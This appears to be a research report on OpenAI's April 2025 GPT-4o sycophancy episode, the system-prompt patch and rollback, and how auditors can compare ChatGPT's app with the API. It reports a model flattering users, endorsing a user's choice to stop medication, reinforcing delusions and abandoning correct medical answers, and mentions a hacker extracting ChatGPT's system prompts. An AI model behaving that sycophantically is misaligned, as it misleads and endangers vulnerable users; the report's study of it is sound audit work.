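OpenAI said it had to choose between good test results and the "subjective flags" of a few experts. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later it said this was "the wrong call".

Lambert had some sympathy for OpenAI. He estimated that a review like this involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so it's hard for them to hold back a model because a colleague finds it odd. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the vibe checks.

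The update's many good results didn't contradict the testers' concern, because none of them measured it. A high coding score doesn't show whether a model flatters people, and the update's popularity in the A/B test is what one would expect from a flattering model.

Commercial pressure may also have affected the decision. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

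Some people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and had withdrawn it only because of the backlash. Lambert disagreed and called the sycophancy a simple training and evaluation error. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, and reported that they weren't thinking about user retention.

This is compatible with the New York Times account. The people who trained the candidate models may not have been thinking about retention, even if their colleagues then favoured the one that brought users back. The evidence suggests that OpenAI rewarded flattery unintentionally and had a commercial reason not to scrutinise a popular model too closely.

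Georgetown Law considered another possible cause, OpenAI's reduced capacity for safety work. The company had lost many safety researchers over the previous year, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. This may have made mistakes more likely in general, but it explains little about this one, because the testers noticed a problem in the time they had.

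Several facts that could settle the question remain private. Georgetown Law asked who approved the update, how it scored on OpenAI's internal measures and what score it needed. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covered its records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company that October, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported. Their allegation concerns the product as a whole, so even a ruling in their favour might not reveal what OpenAI intended with this update.

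### The prompt patch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which was much quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

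| Time in 2025 | Model in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 to 25 | Update gradually replacing the previous version | Original |
| April 25 to late April 27 | Update | Original |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | Update | Patched |
| April 28 to 29 | Previous version gradually replacing the update | Patched |

The release note's date of April 25 is therefore a day late for some users. People in the A/B test had used the model earlier, on dates that OpenAI hasn't given. The time of the patch, "late Sunday night," is also approximate. It is presumably California time, since OpenAI has its headquarters there, so the change would probably appear in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) logs on Monday, April 28.

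OpenAI didn't publish the two system prompts, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted them from ChatGPT, and Willison (2025) compared them. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone over the conversation and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced this passage with instructions to be warm but honest, direct and professional, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

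Willison reported in a correction that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase in the old system prompt wasn't to blame for the sycophancy. Other observers had also reported that the phrase was in the prompt long before the update. Willison had at first called the old passage the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had posted that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the company had found an "antidote". The new wording was a temporary workaround while OpenAI replaced the model.

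OpenAI said it made the patch to reduce "much of the negative impact", but it published no measurements of how well this worked. Anyone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday and again on Monday morning may have seen less flattery even though the model was the same. Adler told Goldman that this kind of instruction, telling a model not to be sycophantic, might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious.

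### The version that OpenAI restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified the version that OpenAI restored as GG, released in late March, which fits the release notes' entry for March 27.

GG, the March update, also had problems. During the episode, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying, in a post that Willison quoted. That would include GG as well as the April update. OpenAI could have reverted to an earlier version, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

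There were signs of trouble before the April launch. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG didn't come out until March 27, so at least some of these conversations were probably with the January version.

After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea metaphorically, but said there was no evidence that anyone is a literal deity. The answer was more sensible than many from the previous weekend, though one question isn't enough to tell how much the model had improved.

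Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters described harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so the few days of the April update can't account for all of them. This also makes the March version a poor baseline for an audit, because comparing it with the April version would show only the sycophancy that the update added, not any that both versions shared.

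## Whether API tests could have found the April 2025 fault

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies that tested models for sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs. Outside testers may therefore have missed the April 2025 fault because they were testing a different model from the one in ChatGPT.

That explanation combines three claims: that no dated snapshot contained the update, that the chatgpt-4o-latest alias didn't contain it either, and that a tester with the right model would have caught the fault. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. The studies were tests by researchers and did not formally certify GPT-4o, although people sometimes call this kind of research auditing.

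### The dated snapshots

The dated GPT-4o snapshots almost certainly never contained the April 2025 update. The newest text snapshot was already five months old when OpenAI released the update. To put the update in a dated snapshot, OpenAI would have had to alter a model it sold as fixed or release a new one without listing it, and nothing suggests that it did either. Both of OpenAI's accounts describe the fault as part of an update to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT".

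*The User Is Always… a Genius!* seems to contradict this, because it calls the update gpt-4o-2025-04-25 and the restored model gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The changelog has no snapshot with the first name, although it looks like one a developer could have requested. The second is a real snapshot but almost certainly the wrong one, because the New York Times investigation found that OpenAI went back to its version from late March. Anyone who relied on these names might test the November snapshot, believing that ChatGPT users got it back on April 29.

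A test of a dated snapshot on April 26 would therefore have given the same result as one on April 20, apart from random variation between runs, so it couldn't have detected the update. It could still have shown that GPT-4o tended to side with users, because the older snapshots did too.

### What tests of the older versions found

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested the oldest snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13. They asked it 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions, then argued for a wrong answer if it had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. They used four strengths of argument. The weakest only told the model it was incorrect, and the strongest added a citation and abstract written by another language model.

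GPT-4o changed its answer in 56.71% of cases, and about three quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Fanous and colleagues call this "progressive" sycophancy, although a model that accepts a valid correction is often doing what the user needs.

More worryingly, GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.40% of cases. This percentage is of all the replies analyzed, including those to questions GPT-4o had initially got wrong, so the rate among its initially right answers must have been higher.

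Medical questions accounted for 809 of the 971 changes from right to wrong. So nearly a year before ChatGPT congratulated a user for stopping their medication, an API test could have shown that GPT-4o sometimes abandoned correct medical answers when users disputed them. The April case differs from SycEval's tests, though, because the user was announcing a decision rather than disputing an answer.

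Fanous and colleagues called the model "ChatGPT-4o" and left its settings at their defaults, "as implemented in everyday use". But everyday ChatGPT users were no longer talking to that model. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o at least four times between the May 2024 snapshot and March 2025, when the team revised the paper.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to what users complained about in April. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, tests whether a model protects the user's self-image when criticism would be more appropriate. It includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, with human answers for comparison, and 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took the top comment on each post as the verdict, and chose the posts so that half of the posters were at fault.

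In one case, the poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The Reddit verdict went against the poster, but GPT-4o took their side and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

| ELEPHANT measure | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|
| Used indirect language when giving advice | 98% (humans: 20%) |
| Cleared an at-fault poster when it could give only a verdict | 52% |
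| Cleared an at-fault poster when it could answer freely | 36% |
| Blamed a poster whom Reddit had cleared, when it could give only a verdict | 5% |

The 36% is a cautious estimate because Cheng and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as a verdict against the poster. In the last two verdict-only results, GPT-4o usually sided with the user when it disagreed with Reddit.

In the ELEPHANT paper, Cheng and colleagues wrote only that they used GPT-4o through the API, without naming the snapshot. Myra Cheng told VentureBeat that it was "a version of the model from late 2024", from before the sycophantic update and its reversal. That description best fits gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but if the team requested the undated name gpt-4o, they would have received the August snapshot. When Klem and Peters reused ELEPHANT in 2026, they scored the replies with the November snapshot and said they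 were following Cheng and colleagues. This is weak support for November, because it concerns the model used for scoring rather than the model tested.

This uncertainty matters when comparing SycEval and ELEPHANT because the two benchmarks rank models differently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT. GPT-4o had the lowest sycophancy rate of the three models in SycEval but one of the highest of the eight in ELEPHANT.

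The results probably reversed mainly because the benchmarks measure different behaviour, but they also tested different models. SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their versions of GPT-4o were almost certainly different too. These results don't show how much each difference contributed to the reversal.

### What the alias returned in late April

Developers could have reached the April update through the API only by using chatgpt-4o-latest. It is unknown whether those who used that name received the update.

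OpenAI describes the alias in general terms as following ChatGPT's model, and the alias did follow it for the March 27 update. This is the best reason to think developers also received the April update four weeks later, but it assumes OpenAI followed the same practice.

OpenAI's long account of the April episode doesn't mention the API. OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑4o traffic is now using this previous version", which might include traffic to the alias but can't mean all GPT-4o traffic, because the dated snapshots never changed. The update was also so short-lived that the alias may never have been switched to it.

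The OpenAI developer forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* doesn't resolve this, because no staff member explained what had happened to the alias and no participant reported testing it. Participants mostly discussed the flattery, and one suggested that OpenAI give significant updates minor version numbers so that users could stay on a stable version.

In May 2025, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether the company had really solved the problem. His work came too late to help, because tests of the repaired model can't show what developers had received before the repair.

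There are three main possibilities, and an outside tester would have had a different experience under each.

| What OpenAI may have done | Alias on Saturday, April 26 | Alias early on Monday, April 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the alias together with ChatGPT | April update | April update |
| Moved the alias a few days late | March version | Possibly the April update |
| Left the alias alone | March version | March version |

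The alias probably carried the update for at least part of that period, because OpenAI had told developers it would work that way. But a general description is weak evidence about one particular weekend, and it isn't enough to establish whether API customers were exposed to the faulty model.

Old logs or a clear statement from OpenAI could settle the question. A developer who sent the same prompts to the alias on April 22, April 26 and April 30, and kept the replies, could check whether they were more flattering on April 26 than on the other two dates. They would need a fair number of prompts, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

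Even if the alias pointed to the same model as ChatGPT, it lacked ChatGPT's system prompt, so the emergency instructions that OpenAI added to ChatGPT late on April 27 wouldn't have reached developers. A tester using the alias the next morning might therefore have found more flattery than ChatGPT users were getting.

Prompt wording can matter a good deal. When Cheng and colleagues added a sentence asking for direct advice "even if critical", GPT-4o cleared 41% of at-fault posters in verdict-only answers, down from 52%, and blamed 10% of blameless posters, up from 5%.

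### Why the right model wasn't enough

A tester needed the right version of the model to detect the April 2025 fault, but having it didn't guarantee that they would. OpenAI had the exact model it later released and could test it for as long as it liked. It still missed the fault, because none of its launch evaluations measured sycophancy and it overruled the testers who were uneasy.

OpenAI's failure doesn't mean an increase in sycophancy is hard to measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version prompted to be more sycophantic.

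The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. The sycophantic version was also significantly more flattering in all 30 of the decision tasks. The difference was easy to find with both versions available and a suitable measure. But the researchers had deliberately made one version sycophantic, and the change in April may have been smaller, since OpenAI's accounts don't give its size.

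Such a test can also be short. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models by sending each one 60 standard opening messages and analysing the first replies. OpenAI could have run a similar test on every candidate before choosing one.

Their results also suggest that companies can't rely on user approval to detect sycophancy. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, but people in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the model that turned out to be too flattering. Perhaps training on thumbs-up ratings taught the OpenAI model to flatter in ways that people liked, while a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic did so more clumsily.

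An outside tester with access to the April model would also have needed to measure the right behaviour. The April update's most conspicuous faults were praise and validation. Of the 70 papers on sycophancy that Ye and colleagues reviewed, only 12 covered explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and 11 covered endorsing the user's emotions. Far more, 44, covered cases in which a model abandons or contradicts a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. A tester who picked a method at random would therefore probably have measured something other than praise or validation.

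It's possible that the update also made GPT-4o more likely to abandon correct answers, in which case a test like SycEval would have detected it. But one kind of sycophancy is a poor guide to another. *Syco-bench* has four tests, which measure whether a model:

- sides with the user against a friend in an argument;
- shifts its position to match the user's;
- favours an idea more when it believes the idea is the user's;
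- plays along with delusional statements.

The scores on these tests were only weakly related across models, so a good score on the first test would have been little help in predicting how a model would respond to a user who believed they were a prophet.

Syco-bench also ran models with and without the system prompt from the provider's web app, which helps separate the prompt's effect from the model's. However, its written description doesn't identify which version of GPT-4o it used, so the results can't help date the fault. A tester also couldn't have recreated the April model by adding ChatGPT's prompt to an older snapshot, because the main problem came from training.

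Some measures also had almost no room to get worse. The GPT-4o version tested in ELEPHANT already used indirect language in 98% of its advice, so this score could have risen by only two percentage points even if the April update had been far more evasive. The share of at-fault posters whom the model cleared started at 52%, so it would have been a better measure.

The tester would also have needed a result from ChatGPT's March version to show that the update caused a high score. Someone who first ran ELEPHANT on April 26 might have got a high score, but the older snapshots had high scores too. If OpenAI had already moved the alias to the new version, it was too late to test the March one.

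An invented example shows how many questions this comparison would have needed. Suppose a tester ran the same posts on the March and April versions, and the share of at-fault posters whom the model cleared rose from 52% to 57%. If *n* is the number of posts and we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√[(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.57 × 0.43) / *n*]

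With all 2,000 at-fault posts in ELEPHANT, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A five-point rise is roughly three times that, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 7 points, and the tester couldn't tell the same rise from noise.

One useful check didn't require the finished model. Cheng and colleagues looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets that record which of two replies people preferred. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language. OpenAI could have examined its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the same way before using it as a reward signal, but outsiders didn't have that data.

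### What outsiders could have done in time

Formal safety documents wouldn't have given outsiders an earlier warning. The GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, covers risk tests of models at least ten months older than the April update.

OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches". It brings in outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, for potentially frontier models and risky new kinds of product. Its account of the April review doesn't mention a new system card or outside red teaming. The only outsiders known to have used the model before its release were the ChatGPT users in the A/B test.

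An independent researcher could therefore have tested the update only from April 24, three days before OpenAI recognised the problem. An API test in those three days might have shown how widespread the flattery was, which screenshots couldn't do. It could have brought the rollback forward only if it was done very quickly, and it couldn't have prevented the launch.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and publish known limitations with its smaller updates. It also planned, though only "in some cases", to let some users opt in to an "alpha" phase and comment on a model. This would give outsiders a chance to find a fault before the model's general release.

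## Choosing between the app, the moving alias and the dated snapshot

In autumn 2025, an auditor could reach a model called GPT-4o by typing into ChatGPT, or by requesting either chatgpt-4o-latest or a dated snapshot through the API. Only the first route included the rest of the app.

In the app, OpenAI adds several layers between the model and the user. Any of them can change a reply, even if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same.

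### What ChatGPT adds to the model

The *system prompt* is the best-documented layer. OpenAI's emergency patch of April 27, 2025 changed ChatGPT's instructions while the faulty model was still running, and API calls don't include those instructions. By January 2026, users could also choose a base style in ChatGPT's settings and adjust warmth and emoji separately.

*Memory and personalisation* give the model information that isn't in the user's message. An API call contains only what the developer sends, while ChatGPT can draw on saved facts and earlier conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for both free and paying users, but only Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got enhanced personalisation at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

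ChatGPT also comes with tools. In October 2026, it became able to put calculators, diagrams and other interactive elements in its answers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The current API alias, chat-latest, supports web search and several other tools, but the developer has to switch them on. Given the same question about a medicine, the app might therefore search the web while the model called through the API relies on its training.

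*Safety filters* can be stricter in the app. Klem and Peters cite a study of GPT-5 that found stronger moderation of sensitive prompts, such as ones involving hate speech, in the app than in the API. In 2026, OpenAI also added "safety summaries", short notes about a user's earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use if a later one suggests a risk of suicide or violence (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

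*Sampling settings* control how the model picks each word. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Developers can set it for many models, but ChatGPT users can't. The closest documented example of a change to such a setting in ChatGPT involves how long a model reasons before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. Users who chose Extended for longer reasoning got less than before until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4.

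A user may be in an A/B test without knowing it. In April 2025, some people were talking to the sycophantic model before OpenAI released it to everyone else.

### How the router changes which model answers

The router can replace the model a user selected. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 to choose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon also use the router to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

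By late September, OpenAI was testing a router that could send sensitive messages to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. For example, a user who had selected GPT-4o might write about a bad week at work. If the system judged that message sensitive, GPT-5 might answer it. GPT-4o could then answer the next message, about dinner, and the menu would have shown GPT-4o throughout.

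From October 3, OpenAI sent sensitive messages from GPT-4o chats to GPT-5 Instant. On October 27, OpenAI confirmed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to "safer models". Users couldn't turn this off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

It isn't clear what triggered a switch. OpenAI's first announcement gave "acute distress" as its example, but Turley referred more broadly to sensitive and emotional topics. The Decoder reported that in tests by a user called Lex, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered a switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Users also identified two models that weren't in the menu. One, gpt-5-chat-safety, handled emotional messages, and the other, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to handle requests for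 something potentially illegal.

The router probably affects audits much more than ordinary use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thinking, and 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even with no overlap, these categories would total fewer than one message in a thousand. In a test of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users, nearly every message might fall into one of them.

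The switch could also change the results substantially. In OpenAI's comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. An auditor who unknowingly received GPT-5's replies could easily conclude that GPT-4o was safer than it was.

Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but its answer is unreliable. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user called Diana (2025) complained that GPT-4o's writing had become emotionally flatter since about October 9. Another participant quoted an OpenAI help article, which said that a model can misidentify itself and that users should rely on the "Used GPT-5" note attached to a reply. One participant could see this note on a computer only by hovering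 over a small icon, and couldn't find it in the mobile app.

The router might explain some of what Diana noticed in ChatGPT. But Diana also reported the change among API users, and Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that OpenAI routed API requests for GPT-4o this way. They relied on OpenAI's announcements and didn't test the router, so this isn't proof. Still, OpenAI presented the router as a ChatGPT feature, and developers who request a model by name could reasonably complain if they got another one.

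Routing has since come to depend on the user's plan. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. The change did not concern sensitive questions.

### The three routes compared

The API costs in this table are for a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length.

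| | ChatGPT app | Moving alias | Dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds fixed | Only the settings that the tester can choose | The tester's instructions, but not the model | The model and the tester's instructions |
| What it leaves out | Control over OpenAI's instructions, routing and sampling | The app's layers | The app's layers and any later changes to ChatGPT's model |
| Can someone repeat the test later? | No, because OpenAI keeps changing the app | Only until OpenAI replaces the model | Yes, until OpenAI closes the snapshot |
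| Cost | Subscriptions and a lot of staff time | $10 for chatgpt-4o-latest, $17.50 for chat-latest | $6.25 for GPT-4o |
| Strongest claim it supports | What users with a given plan and settings received on given dates | How ChatGPT's model behaved outside the app on given dates | How one fixed model behaves |

The figure for chat-latest uses the price OpenAI listed when the alias followed its Instant models, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Cost is rarely the obstacle. On the lowest paid tier, OpenAI allowed 30,000 tokens a minute through chat-latest, enough to finish the thousand questions in a little over half an hour. Kirgis and colleagues tested two models in the app, with 14 conversations of 20 turns for each model, so their research assistants had to paste 560 messages into ChatGPT by hand.

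### When an API test is the better choice

Being able to run many conversations is a serious advantage. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their small number of conversations limits their statistical analysis. A study of that size can detect a large difference but could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points, which might still affect millions of conversations.

An API test also lets the auditor control what the model receives. If ChatGPT flatters someone's business plan, the cause might be the model, the system prompt or something ChatGPT remembers about the user. Through the API, the auditor can send the same plan with and without a particular instruction and see whether the reply changes. This is much harder in the app, where OpenAI might change several parts of the system at once without telling anyone.

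The API model is also the right one to test for some questions. Many people use GPT-4o through another company's product, such as a travel company's booking assistant, which doesn't use ChatGPT's router or memory. Testing the dated snapshot with that company's instructions would be closer to their experience than any test of ChatGPT.

The argument against testing through the API is that most of the public doesn't use it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that researchers should test chatbots in conditions as close as possible to real use, and they consider their small app study more informative for this purpose than a larger automated one. Klem and Peters reach a similar conclusion. Auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results, because the difference between app and API varies with the product and the behaviour, and sometimes changes direction.

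I think the choice should depend on the claim the auditor wants to make. A claim about what ChatGPT users experienced needs at least some evidence from the app, while a claim about why the model behaved that way usually needs the API. One practical design is to run a large set of prompts through the alias and a smaller random sample of them through the app. If the auditor instead picks the prompts that produced the most flattery through the alias, the app may look better simply because unusually high scores tend to fall on a repeat test.

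### How to test the app

Kirgis and colleagues and Klem and Peters used different methods, but their studies suggest much the same procedure:

1. Open new accounts on the plan that the claim will be about.
2. Leave the style settings at their defaults and turn memory off, or give every account the same history if memory is what you want to test.
3. Select the model by name.
4. Start a fresh conversation for each run, and run each prompt several times.
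5. Record the date, time, plan and device, and whether you used the website or a mobile app.
6. Save any note showing which model wrote each reply.
7. Keep the full transcripts, including failed and interrupted runs.

Kirgis and colleagues opened new Plus accounts and used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next. Now that OpenAI has introduced safety summaries, starting a new conversation on an old account may not prevent that influence. A tester who has already sent ten messages about self-harm might get a more cautious answer to the eleventh. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether temporary chats are exempt, so it's safer to spread sensitive scenarios across several accounts.

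A new account isn't typical, however, because most regular users have months of history. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes ChatGPT more likely to reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this. An auditor could test it by giving one group of accounts the same earlier conversations and another group none. The auditor should keep a copy of those conversations because, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered*, ChatGPT shows users only some of the chats and files behind an answer.

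Klem and Peters needed the third step halfway through their study. On May 5, 2026, after they had finished one set of prompts and before they started the next, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. They then set their software to select GPT-5.3 explicitly. If they had kept using the default, they would have compared two models without meaning to.

Even when the safety router isn't involved, a different model from the one selected may answer. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but didn't list it in the menu. A long testing session could end on a different model from the one it began with. In August 2025, The Decoder reported that hovering over the Regenerate button showed which model wrote an answer. Testers should check whether this still works before they start.

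Repeating each prompt shows how much the replies vary. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to each app three times and scored the replies for validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. All three replies got the same score in 75.8% of cases, so a single screenshot can mislead about a prompt. Results from many prompts are steadier. When Klem and Peters analysed the three runs separately, they reached the same conclusion from all three in 15 of 16 comparisons between app and API.

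The model a ChatGPT user gets can depend on their plan. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. The chat-latest alias follows the model for the first group, so an auditor who wants to know what free users get probably has to test the app.

### Bot detection and OpenAI's terms

Copying messages by hand is slow, so researchers want to automate it. Klem and Peters wrote SycoUI, a program that operates chatbot websites through a browser, and used it to collect 9,000 replies from ChatGPT. They warn that bot detection, interruptions and website changes can stop such programs. SycoUI saves each reply as it arrives and can resume after a failure. ChatGPT also uses CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs, and OpenAI's index of help pages, *ChatGPT*, lists an article about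 them.

The contract is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", get around rate limits or bypass protective measures. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain the same bans. Neither document makes an exception for research. OpenAI can suspend or close an account for a breach, and the user can appeal.

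Under this wording, collecting replies with a program like SycoUI breaks the terms unless OpenAI has agreed to it. Pasting messages by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did, seems to be allowed. Testers still can't share login details or register with false information, so each research assistant needs their own account and can't invent an age to see how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

An Enterprise subscription doesn't lift the ban on automated testing of the app. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, forbid extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs". OpenAI therefore allows automated testing only through the API, although most people use the app. Kirgis and colleagues would like companies to offer an API that reproduces the app as closely as possible, which would solve much of this problem.

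Until then, researchers who want to automate a large test of ChatGPT should ask OpenAI for written permission. But OpenAI would then know about the test in advance, and outsiders couldn't easily rule out that it gave those accounts special treatment.

### How to word a finding

In Kirgis and colleagues' results, GPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The summary "GPT-4o rarely refers users to outside help" would be too broad, because it fits only the API results and doesn't mention the access route.

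Here is an invented example. In November 2025, a team writes 200 messages in which a user announces that they have stopped taking a prescribed medicine. The team sends each message three times and finds that 180 of the 600 replies, or 30%, endorse the decision. The right wording depends on where the replies came from:

- For a dated snapshot: "gpt-4o-2024-11-20, called through the API with no system prompt, endorsed the decision in 180 of 600 replies."
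- For the moving alias: "The model that OpenAI served as chatgpt-4o-latest on November 10 to 12, 2025, called with no system prompt, endorsed the decision in 180 of 600 replies."
- For the app: "On November 10 to 12, 2025, ChatGPT's website endorsed the decision in 180 of 600 replies to new Plus accounts with GPT-4o selected and memory off. Ninety of the 600 replies carried a 'Used GPT-5' note."

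A result from a dated snapshot needs no test date, because the snapshot's name identifies the model, but a result from the moving alias does. A result from the app describes a product, so it has to include the plan and settings.

"GPT-4o endorses stopping medication 30% of the time" is a broader claim than any of these. It covers every version since May 2024, with any system prompt, and implies that the team's 200 messages represent what real users write. For the app, it also counts 90 replies from GPT-5 as GPT-4o's. If none of those 90 endorsed the decision, GPT-4o's own rate was 180 out of 510, or about 35%.

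The team should report both figures. The 30% describes what people who selected GPT-4o would have received, while the 35% covers only GPT-4o's replies to the messages the router left to it, which were probably the less distressed ones.

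## Measuring the difference between the app and the API

A few research teams have sent the same messages to ChatGPT's app and to OpenAI's API and compared the replies. The differences can be large, but neither route is consistently worse. GPT-4o behaved considerably worse through its moving API alias than in the app. About seven months later, one team found GPT-5.3 much more sycophantic in the app than through the API, while another team found no clear difference for the same model.

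### GPT-4o looked worse through the alias

Kirgis and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to people who may be losing touch with reality. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with 14 in each of four conditions: GPT-4o in the app, chatgpt-4o-latest, GPT-5 Instant in the app, and gpt-5-chat-latest.

Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who would let the chatbot lead them into delusional thinking but wouldn't start it. All four conditions used the same 14 opening messages. In one message, the user had slept for two hours and thought it meaningful that the lift had twice stopped at the floor they had in mind.

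Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply. They looked for four negative and four positive behaviours, could flag several instances in one reply, and gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The table shows some of the human graders' scores for GPT-4o, as the average total strength per turn. A score of 12.70 is equivalent to about six moderate instances in every reply. Standard errors are in brackets.

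| Behaviour | chatgpt-4o-latest | GPT-4o in the app | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 (1.48) | 7.40 (1.33) | 5.30 | 2.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 (0.84) | 3.57 (0.71) | 3.02 | 2.7 |
| Escalation | 3.01 (0.50) | 1.73 (0.41) | 1.28 | 2.0 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 (0.38) | 0.44 (0.17) | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 (0.45) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.32 | 0.6 |
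| All positive behaviours | 0.29 (0.07) | 2.39 (0.72) | 2.10 | 2.9 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.79 | 2.1 |

The last column divides each gap by its standard error. For all negative behaviours, that standard error is:

√(1.48² + 1.33²) ≈ 1.99

The gap of 5.30 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For sycophancy, the standard error is √(0.45² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.51. The gap of 0.32 is only 0.6 times that, so it could easily be due to chance.

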